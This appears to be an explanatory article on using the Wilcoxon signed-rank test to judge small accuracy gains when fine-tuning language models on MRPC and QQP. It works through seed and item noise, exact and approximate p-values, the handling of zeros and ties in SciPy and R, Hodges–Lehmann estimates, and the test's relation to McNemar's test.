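# Testing small accuracy gains on paraphrase benchmarks with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test

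## Small accuracy gains on MRPC and QQP, and why they need a test

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test is a statistical test for paired measurements. Researchers in natural language processing use it to compare two ways of training a language model when the difference in accuracy is small. They train the model several times each way, pair up the scores, and check whether the differences favor one method more than chance would easily explain. Such comparisons often use two data sets, the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus (MRPC) and Quora Question Pairs (QQP). Both consist of pairs of sentences or questions, and the model must decide whether the two in each pair have the same meaning.

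Suppose a researcher changes one thing in her recipe for fine-tuning a language model on MRPC, which means training an already pretrained model further on MRPC's labelled examples. She trains several models with the old recipe (the baseline) and several with the new one (the variant), then scores them all on the 408 sentence pairs in MRPC's validation set. The variant's mean accuracy is 0.37 percentage points higher, or about one and a half more correct answers per model on average.

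The change may have caused the gain of one and a half answers. But the gain could also come from luckier random starting weights in the variant's models, from two or three validation pairs that happen to suit the variant, or from the researcher spending longer tuning the variant than the baseline. A significance test can help with the explanations that involve chance, but not with uneven tuning.

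### The two benchmarks

Dolan and Brockett built MRPC from web news, as described in *Automatically Constructing a Corpus of Sentential Paraphrases* (2005). They started with about 13 million sentence pairs from clusters of stories on the same topic, and cut these to 49,375 with rules on length, shared words and known authorship. They then used a classifier to pick out 20,574 likely paraphrases, setting it to over-include so that near misses would get in too, and drew 5,801 of these pairs at random. Two human judges marked each pair as "semantically equivalent" or not, and a third settled the disagreements. In the end, 67% of the pairs were judged equivalent. The first two judges agreed on 84% of the pairs. Their standard was deliberately loose, so a pair could pass even if one sentence had details that the other lacked.

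QQP is a set of question pairs released by the question-and-answer website Quora, each labelled as duplicate or not. Quora's original sampling method returned far more duplicates than non-duplicates, so the company added non-duplicates, including pairs of "related questions" on similar topics. It warned that the resulting dataset does not represent what people ask on the site. Sharma, Graesser and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Language Understanding with the Quora Question Pairs Dataset*, counted 404,290 labelled pairs, 63% of them non-duplicates, and found some of the labelling subjective. They also found that 111,780 of the 537,933 distinct questions occur in more than one pair, and that one question occurs 158 times. The pairs are therefore not fully independent of one another.

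Both data sets belong to GLUE, a suite of nine English language-understanding tasks with a public leaderboard, which Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) introduced in *GLUE*. Because the labels in both are unbalanced, GLUE uses two metrics. Accuracy is the share of pairs that the model classifies correctly. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of pairs labelled as paraphrases that really are) and recall (the share of true paraphrases that the model finds). A model that labelled every pair in MRPC a paraphrase would get about 68% accuracy and an F1 of about 81%. Some papers, such as Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues' (2020) *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, average the two metrics into one MRPC score. A gain in that average can't be converted into a number of correct answers, so a reader should check which metric a paper reports before doing the arithmetic below.

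The sizes in this table are those of Hugging Face's *GLUE*, a hosted copy of the data.

| | MRPC | QQP |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the pairs | web news | questions on Quora |
| Commoner label | paraphrase, 68% | not duplicate, 63% |
| Training pairs | 3,668 | 363,846 |
| Validation pairs | 408 | 40,430 |
| Test pairs | 1,725 | 390,965 |
| Worth of one validation item | 0.245 points | 0.0025 points |
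| Validation items in a gain of 0.37 points | 1.5 | 150 |

The same 0.37 points corresponds to a hundred times as many answers on QQP as on MRPC. On MRPC, a gain of 0.37 points is possible only as an average over several runs, because a single run's score changes in steps of 0.245 points.

GLUE's organisers withhold the test labels, so researchers have to upload predictions to the GLUE website to get a test score for each task. Most comparisons therefore use the validation set, as *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (Zhou, Savova and Wang, 2025) does for this reason. *Striking a Balance* (Kumar and Joshi, 2022) instead cuts a new test set out of the training data, with 366 pairs for MRPC and 36,384 for QQP. *NeuroAda* (2025) splits the validation set, using one part to choose the best checkpoint (a saved state of the model during training) and the other for the final score,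 so that the reported accuracy doesn't come from the items used to choose the checkpoint. However, it splits small validation sets in half, which leaves only 204 MRPC pairs for the final score, each worth 0.49 percentage points of accuracy.

Scoring models on MRPC's test set is a better option, though few researchers seem to use it. Dolan and Brockett published labels for all 5,801 pairs, and GLUE's three MRPC splits add up to exactly 5,801, so the original release includes the labels for GLUE's 1,725 test pairs. A researcher who matches up the files can score models on more than four times as many pairs as the development set contains. This isn't possible for QQP, because Wang and colleagues obtained its test labels privately. They also note that the mix of labels in QQP's test set differs from that in its training set.

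### Why researchers still use them

Models have had little room to improve on either benchmark for years. Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, gave crowdworkers short instructions and 20 practice examples per task, then took the majority vote of five workers on 500 test pairs. The vote was 80.8% accurate on MRPC and 80.4% on QQP. BERT-large, an early pretrained language model, already scored 85.4% and 89.3%. The comparison slightly favoured BERT, which had trained on thousands of labelled examples and could learn the quirks of the labelling. Nangia and Bowman struggled to write concise instructions that matched QQP's labels. In 2025 Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a model of the same family, and got average accuracies of 90.3% and 92.0%.

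Recent papers that report these scores mostly compare training methods, to see whether a procedure that uses fewer resources or is otherwise altered loses accuracy. Many of the methods are variants of LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains small added matrices. For example, *Expert Pyramid Tuning* (2026) reports results on both MRPC and QQP, and *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026), a paper on saving memory, reports GLUE results for RoBERTa-base.

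One reason MRPC and QQP remain in use is that MRPC is small enough to train on repeatedly. *Ladder Up, Memory Down* (2025) fine-tuned models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on it with a single 32 GB graphics card, using four seeds for each result. Another reason is that new methods can be compared with published scores. *HyperAdapt* (2025) compares a new method, run over five seeds, with LoRA and full fine-tuning scores from an earlier paper, which avoids running the baselines again. However, a paired test needs individual scores, which cannot be recovered from a published mean and standard deviation.

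The gaps between methods on MRPC and QQP are often tiny. In *AdaFRUGAL* (2026), full fine-tuning of RoBERTa-base scores 90.2 on MRPC and 91.9 on QQP, while one of the paper's own memory-saving methods scores 89.3 and 91.5. Some papers also don't repeat their runs. *TuckA* (2025) uses only seed 42 for all its reported language-understanding results, so readers can't tell from them how much the scores would change with another seed.

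There is also some evidence that fine-tuning on GLUE can hide real differences between models. *Evaluating Federated Pre-Training* (Großer, Heuer and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 small models whose pretraining had gone very unevenly, with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, ranging from 89 to 384. After full fine-tuning, their overall GLUE scores all fell between 50.0 and 53.1, in an order that did not match the pretraining order. Five models with random weights and no pretraining scored between 50.9 and 52.6. These models had only 16 million parameters, compared with BERT-large's 340 million, so the result may not carry over to the models in the papers above. It is still a reason not to read much into a difference of a fraction of a point without knowing how much the score varies by itself.

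### Runs, seeds and the two sources of noise

To fine-tune a pretrained model, the researcher adds a small output layer for the task, with random starting weights. The researcher then trains the model on the labelled pairs in small batches, taken in random order, and adjusts the weights after each batch to reduce the errors. Dodge and colleagues used batches of 16 and went through the data three times. Their output layer had 2,048 weights, or 0.0006% of the model.

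A seed is the number that fixes the random choices, such as the new layer's starting weights and the order of the data. A run is one complete fine-tuning with one seed, and it yields one accuracy score. Seed noise is the variation in accuracy between runs that differ only in their seed.

Dodge and colleagues measured how much scores vary between runs by fine-tuning BERT-large on MRPC 625 times, once for each combination of 25 sets of starting weights and 25 data orders, changing nothing else. The starting weights and the data order contributed about equally to the spread, and some runs failed, scoring close to a model that always predicts the more common label. The best run reached 91.4 on their average of accuracy and F1, while two earlier papers had reported 88.0 and 90.7 for the same model. Picking the best of many runs therefore beat both earlier results by more than the 0.37 points of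 the opening case, without any new method.

Changing only the random seed can change many individual answers even where accuracy hardly moves. On QQP, Zhou and colleagues found that two runs differing only in their seed agreed on 96% of items on average. The other 4% is about 1,600 question pairs in the validation set. Since there are only two labels, exactly one of the two models is right on each of these pairs, which are called discordant. The gains and losses on them nearly cancel in the total.

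Item noise is the variation in scores that comes from which test items were drawn. MRPC's 5,801 pairs were drawn at random from the 20,574 that the classifier accepted, and only 408 of them ended up in the validation set. A different 408 would have given both recipes somewhat different scores. For a single accuracy near 90%, item noise alone gives a standard error of about 1.5 points, though scoring both models on the same items removes part of that noise from the comparison.

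More runs do not reduce item noise, because every run is evaluated on the same 408 pairs. With a thousand seeds, the researcher in the opening case would know the variant's advantage on those pairs almost exactly, but not whether it holds on another 408. A larger test set compares two particular trained models more precisely, but it does not show whether the next seed would reverse the order.

Uneven tuning differs from both because repetition does not average it out. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 variants of LoRA in more than 3,000 experiments. Results depended far more on the learning rate (the size of the weight adjustments) than on other settings, and plain LoRA with proper settings matched or beat most of the variants. If the baseline in the opening case has a poor learning rate, the 0.37-point gain may be repeatable and still provide little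 evidence about the change under study.

### The terms of a significance test

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, which in the opening case is that the change to the recipe has no effect on accuracy and the variant's scores differ from the baseline's only through noise. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis holds, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. If the p-value is 0.20, one experiment in five would show a difference at least as extreme as this one even if the change did nothing. This does not mean there is a 20% chance that the change did nothing. To work out that probability, the researcher would also need to know how often changes of this kind help, and by how much.

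She will call the result significant if the p-value is below the significance level, which she has to choose before seeing the scores. The usual choice is 0.05, but Kumar and Joshi used 0.01 for their main results.

She also has to decide which results count as extreme. In a two-sided test, large differences in either direction count, so a loss of 0.37 points would be as much evidence against the null hypothesis as a gain of 0.37. In a one-sided test, only differences in the direction she named beforehand count. If the scores go that way, the one-sided p-value in the Wilcoxon test is half the two-sided one, so 0.08 becomes 0.04. The smaller p-value makes it tempting to choose the side after looking at the results, but doing so doubles the risk of a false alarm. A one-sided test for a gain also cannot show that the change did harm.

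A Type I error occurs when a change does nothing but the test comes out significant anyway. The significance level caps how often this happens. At 0.05, a researcher who tests twenty useless changes should expect at most one to pass on average.

A Type II error would mean that the change really does add 0.37 points but the test fails to reach significance. Kumar and Joshi's study shows how hard such an error can be to rule out. They added a training objective that pushes a model towards the same answer when the two sentences swap places, and reported no significant loss of accuracy on MRPC. For one version, BERT-base's mean accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.6%, a difference of about six of their 366 test pairs. That drop could be noise, but a test on so few pairs could easily miss a real loss of that size.

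Power is the probability that a test gives a significant result when a difference of a stated size exists. It equals one minus the probability of a Type II error, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. An experiment with 80% power to detect a gain of two points may have very little power to detect a gain of 0.37 points. Power also depends on the significance level. A researcher who lowers the level from 0.05 to 0.01 without adding runs will get fewer false positives but miss more real gains.

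## The Wilcoxon signed-rank test step by step

Frank Wilcoxon published the signed-rank test in 1945 in a paper called *Individual Comparisons by Ranking Methods*. The paper also introduced the rank-sum test, which compares two unpaired groups. Both tests are named after Wilcoxon and are easy to mix up.

Wilcoxon's data included 15 pairs of corn plants, each with one cross-fertilised and one self-fertilised plant. The cross-fertilised plant was taller in 13 pairs but much shorter in the other two. Only one of the 13 gains was bigger than the larger of the two losses. The signed-rank test uses both the number of gains and losses and their size. For the corn data, it gives a two-sided p-value of 0.041, according to the documentation of SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing.

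The researcher with the 0.37-point gain on MRPC has the same kind of data. Suppose she trained eight pairs of runs, each pair sharing a seed, and counted the correct answers of each run on the 408 validation items. The variant's count minus the baseline's gives her eight paired differences:

+5, +2, −1, +3, 0, +4, +2, −3

The eight differences add up to 12, so the mean gain is 1.5 items, or 0.37 points. The variant did better with five seeds, worse with two and equally well with one.

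### From differences to rank sums

The procedure in its usual form has four steps.

1. Subtract the baseline's score from the variant's in each pair.
2. Drop any pair whose difference is zero. This leaves n differences, here seven.
3. Ignore the signs and rank the differences by size, giving rank 1 to the smallest. Differences of equal size share the average of the ranks that they occupy.
4. Add up the ranks of the positive differences to get W+, and those of the negative differences to get W−.

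In the example, the two differences of size 2 occupy ranks 2 and 3, so each gets 2.5. The gain of 3 and the loss of 3 occupy ranks 4 and 5, so each gets 4.5.

| Difference (items) | Size | Rank | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 1 | W− |
| +2 | 2 | 2.5 | W+ |
| +2 | 2 | 2.5 | W+ |
| +3 | 3 | 4.5 | W+ |
| −3 | 3 | 4.5 | W− |
| +4 | 4 | 6 | W+ |
| +5 | 5 | 7 | W+ |
| 0 | 0 | none | neither |

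W+ = 2.5 + 2.5 + 4.5 + 6 + 7 = 22.5, and W− = 1 + 4.5 = 5.5. The two sums always add up to n(n+1)/2, which is 28 for seven differences, so either one determines the other. If the change did nothing, each sum would average 14.

Only the order of the sizes matters. If the largest gain were 50 items instead of 5, its rank would still be 7 and W+ would still be 22.5. A single unusual run therefore affects W+ much less than it affects a mean.

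### The null distribution

To turn 5.5 into a p-value, the researcher needs to know how often W− would be that low if the change did nothing. In that case, a gain of any size is as likely as a loss of the same size, so she can keep the seven sizes as they are and treat each sign as a fair coin toss. This gives 2⁷ = 128 equally likely sign patterns. The p-value is the share of these patterns that give a result at least as lopsided as hers.

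For seven differences she can count them by hand. These are all the ways to choose the negative differences so that their ranks add up to 5.5 or less:

| Ranks of the negative differences | W− | Number of patterns |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 1 and 2.5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 4.5 | 4.5 | 2 |
| 2.5 and 2.5 | 5 | 1 |
| 1 and 4.5 | 5.5 | 2 |

That makes 11 patterns, so the one-sided p-value for a gain is 11/128 = 0.086. Another 11 patterns favour the baseline just as strongly, with W+ at 5.5 or less, so the two-sided p-value is 22/128 = 0.172. A change with no effect would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in six, so the eight pairs give only weak evidence of a gain. The p-value also has a minimum, set by the number of pairs, because there are only finitely many patterns.

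Listing every pattern becomes slow as n grows, since each extra pair doubles the number. A recursion avoids the listing. Suppose there are no ties, so that the ranks are 1, 2, …, n, and let u(n, k) be the number of sign patterns for which W− equals k. Either the largest rank, n, belongs to a positive difference, and the other n − 1 ranks must supply the whole of k, or it belongs to a negative difference, and they must supply the remaining k − n. Hence

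u(n, k) = u(n−1, k) + u(n−1, k−n),

starting from u(0, 0) = 1, with u(n, k) = 0 whenever k is negative or greater than n(n+1)/2. For n = 7, the counts for k = 0 to 6 are 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4. Dividing by 2ⁿ gives the probabilities in the tables at the back of statistics textbooks.

The same idea works with tied ranks if the program adds the actual ranks one at a time, doubling them first so that any half ranks become whole numbers.

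### What must be true of the differences

The coin-toss argument rests on two assumptions:

- **Independence.** The paired differences are independent of one another. They would not be if, say, the researcher reused one baseline run in two pairs, because a lucky baseline would then pull both differences down together.
- **Symmetry about zero under the null hypothesis.** If the change has no effect, then for every size k, the difference is as likely to be +k as −k.

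Under these assumptions, once the sizes of the differences are known, each nonzero difference is equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the others. All 2ⁿ sign patterns for the n nonzero differences are therefore equally likely. The ranks depend only on the sizes, so the argument also holds with ties and zeros.

The differences do not need to be normally or identically distributed. Some seeds may give much noisier pairs than others, as long as each difference is symmetric about zero under the null. SciPy's documentation lists identical distribution as an assumption, but the p-value is valid without it. The two scores within a pair may also be correlated, which is usually the reason for pairing them.

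Symmetry may sound like a lot to assume about fine-tuning runs, whose scores often have a long lower tail. However, it follows from a simpler condition. Call the baseline's score X and the variant's score Y. The two are exchangeable if swapping them leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so that the baseline scoring a and the variant b is as likely as the baseline scoring b and the variant a, for all a and b. Then, summing over every possible score a,

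P(Y − X = k) = Σ P(X = a, Y = a + k) = Σ P(X = a + k, Y = a) = P(Y − X = −k).

If the change to the recipe has no effect, "baseline" and "variant" are two names for the same procedure, and their scores are exchangeable as long as the researcher treated both alike. Swapping the two scores in a pair reverses the sign of their difference, so positive and negative differences of the same size are equally likely, and the distribution of differences is symmetric about zero. This holds even if the scores themselves are skewed. For example, if one run in ten fails under both recipes, a failure is as likely to hit the baseline as the variant, so the differences are still symmetric.

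The null hypothesis concerns the whole distribution of differences, not only its average. A variant that makes failed runs more common without changing mean accuracy can break the symmetry that the null hypothesis assumes, which changes how to read the result and sometimes which test to use.

### The normal approximation

Before computers were common, people with more than a few dozen pairs used a normal approximation, and software still falls back on it. Each rank r goes to W+ with probability one half, so it contributes r/2 to the mean of W+ and r²/4 to its variance. With no ties, adding these up gives

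mean = n(n+1)/4 and variance = n(n+1)(2n+1)/24.

For n = 7, the mean is 14 and the variance without ties is 35. In the example, the squared ranks sum to 139, so ties lower the variance slightly to 139/4 = 34.75. The observed W+ of 22.5 is then (22.5 − 14)/√34.75 = 1.44 standard deviations above the mean, which corresponds to a two-sided p-value of 0.149, compared with the exact value of 0.172.

A continuity correction, which moves W+ half a unit towards the mean because W+ changes in steps, gives 0.175. This is closer to the exact value, but half a unit isn't always the best amount. In a 12-pair example on a University of Minnesota course page about the test, the exact one-sided p-value is 0.0335, while a correction of a quarter gives 0.0340 and a correction of a half gives 0.0355. The page recommends a quarter there because average ranks let the sum move in half-steps. The sum in the MRPC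 example also moves in half-steps, but a quarter gives 0.162, which is further from the exact value than the result with a half.

The approximation is least accurate with few pairs and very one-sided results, which researchers comparing fine-tuning recipes often have. If five pairs all favour the variant, with no ties, the exact two-sided p-value is 2/32 = 0.0625, but the approximation without a continuity correction gives 0.043, below the 0.05 threshold. With ten such pairs, the approximation is too high, giving 0.005 where the exact value is 0.002. *Errors in wilcox family functions*, a message to the mailing list for developers of the statistics language R, reported "very distorted p-values" from this approximation.

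The normal approximation can be very good in the middle of the range with as few as 15 pairs. For Wilcoxon's corn plants, SciPy gives a p-value of 0.0409 with the approximation and 0.0413 with the exact method. Older SciPy documentation mentions a typical rule of requiring more than 20 pairs for the approximation. But few people fine-tune a model with more than 20 seeds, and even 20 pairs have only about a million sign patterns, which a computer can check quickly, so paired runs rarely need the approximation.

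### Zeros and ties

The textbook version of the test assumes that no difference is zero and that no two differences have the same size. Zeros and ties are both very common on MRPC's validation set, because scores change in whole items and runs differ by only a few items. The eight differences in the example have a standard deviation of about 2.7 items. If differences are roughly normal with that standard deviation and a mean of 1.5 items, about one in eight will be zero, and a set of eight will almost certainly contain a tie.

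Zeros and ties are much rarer on QQP, where the same gap in accuracy corresponds to a hundred times as many items. If the paired differences had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2 points, or 81 items, about one difference in 200 would be zero. Among eight pairs, the chance that any two differences matched in size would be a little under one in five. A single tie changes the p-value very little.

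Using average ranks for ties changes the null distribution, so a table made for untied ranks is no longer exact. In the MRPC example, W− = 5.5 does not occur in such a table. Rounding up to 6, the cautious choice, gives 14 patterns on each side and a p-value of 28/128 = 0.219, instead of the 0.172 found with the actual ranks. In the University of Minnesota example, the table gives 0.0386 and the actual ranks give 0.0335. Both errors are modest, but counting with the actual ranks avoids them.

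How to handle zeros is more contested. Wilcoxon later advised dropping them, as in the four steps above. The University of Minnesota page accepts this for the signed-rank test, since a difference of zero is the smallest possible and should get no weight in the sum. But it also expresses doubt about ignoring data that favour the null hypothesis: "It still seems like cheating." A seed on which the two recipes tie is some evidence that they perform alike.

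In 1959 the statistician John Pratt proposed another rule, which ranks the zeros along with the other differences but leaves their ranks out of both sums. In the MRPC example, the zero takes rank 1 and the other ranks move up by one, to 2, 3.5, 3.5, 5.5, 5.5, 7 and 8. Now W− = 2 + 5.5 = 7.5 and W+ = 27.5. There are still 128 sign patterns, since a zero has no sign to flip. The 11 patterns counted before all have sums at or below 7.5, and so does one more, in which only the difference of 4 items is negative. Its sum is now 7, below the observed W− of 7.5, whereas before it was 6, above the observed 5.5. The two-sided p-value becomes 24/128 = 0.188.

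Pratt's reason for the rule was a paradox that arises when zeros are dropped. He gave these 13 observations:

0, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11, 14, 15, 17, −18

Without the zero, the single negative value has rank 12 out of 12, and the one-sided p-value for a positive shift is 70/4096 = 0.0171. Lowering every observation by a half should weaken the evidence for a positive shift. But the zero becomes −0.5, so it stays in the sample with a negative sign and the lowest rank, and the p-value falls to 109/8192 = 0.0133. At a significance level of 0.015, making every result worse has turned a non-significant gain into a significant one. With Pratt's rule, the p-value rises from 49/4096 = 0.0120 to 0.0133, as it should.

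These figures also show that Pratt's rule can give a lower p-value than dropping the zeros, although SciPy's documentation describes it as "more conservative". Conover compared the two rules in *On methods of handling ties in the wilcoxon signed-rank test* (1973) and found that each is better at detecting real shifts in some situations. For comparing accuracies, Pratt's rule seems the better default because it can't produce the paradox. The researcher should choose a rule before looking at the p-values, since with a few zeros the choice can determine whether the result falls below 0.05.

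### What SciPy and R return

The two most common implementations treat zeros differently, and both have changed their defaults over the years. The same eight differences can therefore produce several p-values, depending on the software and its version.

SciPy's `wilcoxon` function drops zeros by default. The option `zero_method="pratt"` uses Pratt's rule, and `"zsplit"` ranks the zeros and gives half of their ranks to each side. With no zeros or ties, the function computes an exact p-value for up to 50 pairs. With zeros or ties, it runs through all the sign patterns for up to 13 pairs and uses the normal approximation without a continuity correction for more.

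Setting `method="exact"` does not help in that situation, because SciPy then uses the distribution for untied ranks, which is not exact when there are ties. A researcher with 14 or more pairs and some ties should instead pass a `PermutationMethod` object as the method, with at least 2ⁿ resamples so that the function covers every sign pattern.

In R, `wilcox.test` runs the signed-rank test on two sets of scores if the user adds `paired = TRUE`, and the unpaired rank-sum test otherwise. Until recently, it could not compute exact p-values with ties. It switched to the normal approximation and printed a warning, even when the user had asked for an exact result, as Viechtbauer (2021) pointed out on an R mailing list in *about a p-value < 2.2e-16*. The University of Minnesota page recommends against using the function at all with ties or zeros, which was sound advice for those versions.

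Version 4.6.0 removed the limitation, according to the R Project's *NEWS for R version 4.6.1* (2026). The function now computes exact p-values by default for fewer than 50 values, with or without ties. In its help page, *Wilcoxon Rank Sum and Signed Rank Tests*, the R Project states that exact p-values have followed Pratt's rule for zeros since 4.6.0, and that approximate ones will do so from 4.7.0. In the R Project's test output (2026), the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 give a statistic of 14, the sum of ranks 2 to 5, as the rule requires. Dropping the zero before ranking would have given 10.

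Applied to the eight MRPC differences, the documented rules lead to these results:

| Software and setting | Statistic | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| SciPy, current default | 5.5 | 0.172 |
| SciPy, `zero_method="pratt"` | 7.5 | 0.188 |
| SciPy, `method="exact"` | 5.5 | 0.219 |
| SciPy, `method="asymptotic"` | 5.5 | 0.149 |
| R 4.6.0 and 4.6.1, default | 27.5 | 0.188 |
| R before 4.6.0, default | 22.5 | 0.175 |

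For a two-sided test, SciPy reports the smaller of the two rank sums, while R reports W+ and calls it V. So "W = 5.5" in one paper and "V = 22.5" in another may describe the same data.

None of the p-values in the table is near 0.05, so the choice doesn't affect the conclusion here, but it could in other cases. The log *check results fuzzyRankTests*, which records automatic checks of an R package, shows the p-value for one data set changing from 0.034 in an older version of R to 0.037 in a newer one, while V went from 66.5 to 102. The same shift could as easily happen around 0.05 and change whether a result is significant.

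Older results from SciPy may also be unreliable. Its earlier default used exact p-values only for samples of up to 25 without ties, and the normal approximation otherwise. For six pairs with one zero difference and five gains of different sizes, it would have used the approximation, which gives a p-value of 0.043. The exact p-value after dropping the zero is 0.0625.

Because computers round the decimals they store, two differences that should be equal can come out slightly different when the program subtracts one accuracy from another, and the function then gives them different ranks. SciPy's documentation has an example with four pairs where this moves the p-value from 0.5 to 0.5625. In the MRPC example, SciPy's default would return 0.156 instead of 0.172 if rounding error made the loss of 3 items look slightly smaller than the gain of 3, or 0.203 if it made the loss look slightly larger.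 The development version of R guards against this by comparing values to seven significant digits, a default that the R Project (2026) announced in May.

Accuracies rounded for publication cause the same trouble on a larger scale. On 408 items, 365 and 367 correct answers round to 89.5% and 90.0%, a gap of 0.5 points, while 367 and 369 round to 90.0% and 90.4%, a gap of 0.4, though both gaps are two items. The simplest remedy is to subtract the counts of correct answers first and give the function the whole-number differences, as in `wilcoxon([5, 2, -1, 3, 0, 4, 2, -3])` or `wilcox.test(c(5, 2, -1, 3, 0, 4, 2, -3))`. Someone working from a published table can recover the counts by multiplying each accuracy by 408 and rounding to the nearest whole number.

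### An estimate of the gain

The p-value does not show how large the gain is, so the signed-rank test has a matching measure of size, the Hodges–Lehmann estimate. This is the median of the averages of all pairs of differences, including each difference paired with itself. With n differences, there are n(n+1)/2 such averages.

This calculation keeps the zeros because, according to the University of Minnesota page, ties and zeros are a problem only for the p-value and should make no difference to the estimate. The eight MRPC differences give 36 averages, from −3 (the worst difference averaged with itself) to 5 (the best averaged with itself). In order of size, the 18th is 1.5 and the 19th is 2, so the median is 1.75 items, or 0.43 points. Dropping the zero first would have raised the median to 2 items.

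The estimate matches the test because the rank sums are counts of these averages. The seven nonzero differences give 28 averages, of which 22 are positive, 5 are negative and one, from +3 and −3, is zero. Counting the zero average as a half gives 22.5, which is W+. The Hodges–Lehmann estimate is the gain that balances the two rank sums when subtracted from every difference. Subtracting 1.75 from each of the eight differences and ranking them again gives W+ = W− = 18.

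If the differences are symmetric about a central value, the mean, the median and the Hodges–Lehmann estimator all estimate that value, but unusual runs affect them differently. If a partly failed baseline run turned the gain of 5 items into a gain of 50, the mean would rise from 1.5 items to 7.1, while the Hodges–Lehmann estimate would rise only from 1.75 to 2.

The sorted averages also give a confidence interval, a range of gains compatible with the data. Its endpoints are the averages the same number of places from each end of the list. With eight pairs, using the fourth average from each end gives a confidence level of 1 − 2 × 5/256, or 96.1%, where 5 is the number of sign patterns with a rank sum of 3 or less. For the MRPC runs, the interval goes from −1 to 4 items, or −0.25 to 0.98 points. In R, adding `conf.int = TRUE` to the call prints an interval along with the estimate. SciPy's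 `wilcoxon` returns neither, so a Python user has to compute the averages separately.

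## What counts as one pair: seeds, test items or data sets

The signed-rank test applies the same arithmetic to any list of paired differences, wherever they come from. In the MRPC example, each difference came from one seed. The researcher could instead have compared two of her trained models item by item on the 408 validation sentence pairs, or compared the two recipes' average scores on MRPC and on QQP. Each design tests a different null hypothesis, so a significant result supports a different claim.

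| One pair is | Pairs available | Null hypothesis | Claim if significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| a data set | 2 | on another data set of the same kind, a loss of any size is as likely as a gain of that size | the recipe helps on other data sets |
| a test item | 408 | on another item from the same source, either model is equally likely to be the only one that is right | this trained model beats that one on new items |
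| a seed | 8 | with another seed, a loss of any size on these 408 items is as likely as a gain of that size | the recipe helps with other seeds |

### Data sets as pairs

*Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) recommends the Wilcoxon test for comparing two classifiers over multiple data sets, with one difference per data set. Its worked example compares two versions of C4.5, a program that builds decision trees, on 14 data sets. The version with a tuned setting scored higher on ten, lower on two and the same on two. Demšar splits the ranks of the zero differences evenly between the positive and negative rank sums, which gives sums of 93 and 12, a significant result at the 0.05 level. Dropping the zero differences instead gives an exact two-sided p-value of 0.007.

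The sample size in this example is 14, no matter how many times each program ran. Demšar uses repeated runs on a data set only to get a more reliable score for it. These runs usually train on overlapping samples, so their results are related, and he knew of no test for several data sets that could account for this. Results on separate data sets are much closer to independent.

If each data set counts as one pair, a researcher who has only MRPC and QQP cannot get a significant result. Two differences have four possible sign patterns, so even if the variant is more accurate on both data sets, the two-sided p-value is 2/4 = 0.5. With all nine GLUE tasks, the p-value could fall as low as 2/512 = 0.004, but the claim would then be about English language-understanding tasks in general.

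Counting every combination of data set and model as a pair gives more pairs, but they are not independent, because results from the same data set tend to be alike. Taherkhani, Shin and colleagues (2024) counted pairs this way in *Toward Automated Validation of Language Model Synthesized Test Cases using Semantic Entropy*, which compared ways of filtering out faulty software tests written by language models. They ran four models on four data sets and gave the Wilcoxon test 16 pairs. Their filter raised the share of valid tests by 19 to 29 points on one data set, depending on the model, and by only 8 to 15 points on another. If the claim is about new data sets, the 16 pairs are equivalent to far fewer than 16 independent ones. Averaging over the models first would leave four pairs, and the smallest attainable one-sided p-value would be 1/16, or 0.0625.

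### Test items as pairs

Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2018), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Testing Statistical Significance in Natural Language Processing*, considered the case where two systems process the same test set, so that each item gives a pair of scores. If the test statistic has a known distribution, such as the normal, they recommend a parametric test like the paired t-test because it has more power. Otherwise the choice depends on the size of the test set. For a small one they recommend the bootstrap, which redraws the items with replacement many times, or a randomization test, which swaps the two systems' scores at random. For a very large one they recommend tests that need no resampling, including the sign test, McNemar's test and the Wilcoxon test.

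The second step is mainly about computing time, which matters less than it used to. A laptop can reshuffle the scores on QQP's 40,430 validation items ten thousand times in seconds. The advice on small test sets is also awkward, because the same guide warns that the bootstrap works less well on them. The randomization test is therefore the safer of the two for MRPC's 408 items.

McNemar's test compares two models by counting how many of the discordant items, those that only one model gets right, each model gets right. Dror and colleagues state its null hypothesis as both models getting the same proportion of items right, and consider the test appropriate for binary classification. They say the Wilcoxon test can be applied to most language-processing experiments and is more powerful than the sign test and its variants, including McNemar's, because it also uses the sizes of the differences.

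The main guide's companion table, *Recommended Statistical Significance Tests for NLP Tasks* (Dror and Reichart, 2018), is more restrictive. It lists the t-test, the bootstrap and the permutation test for accuracy, and the Wilcoxon test only for perplexity. It also lists McNemar's test for two-by-two tables, but describes such a table as one system's true and false positives and negatives. McNemar's test needs the two-by-two table in the main guide, which cross-tabulates the two systems' outcomes on each item.

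Of 180 experimental papers at the 2017 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Dror and colleagues found 63 that reported a significance test. Only three of those used the Wilcoxon test, and two used McNemar's.

### Why the Wilcoxon test becomes McNemar's test

The Wilcoxon test has an advantage over McNemar's only if the nonzero differences between paired scores vary in size. On MRPC and QQP, a model's answer to an item is either right or wrong, so when each item is a pair, all the nonzero differences are the same size.

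Let b be the number of items that only the variant's model gets right, and c the number that only the baseline's model gets right. Scoring a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0 gives b differences of +1, c differences of −1, and zeros everywhere else. Once the zeros are gone, all b + c differences have the same size, so they all share one average rank. Call it r. Then

W+ − W− = r(b − c).

Under the null hypothesis each sign is a fair coin toss, so each discordant item adds r² to the variance of this quantity, whose mean is zero. Its standard deviation is therefore r√(b + c), and

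z = r(b − c) / (r√(b + c)) = (b − c) / √(b + c).

The rank cancels out, leaving McNemar's statistic, which textbooks usually print in squared form, (b − c)²/(b + c). Pratt's rule for zero differences changes the rank r but not z.

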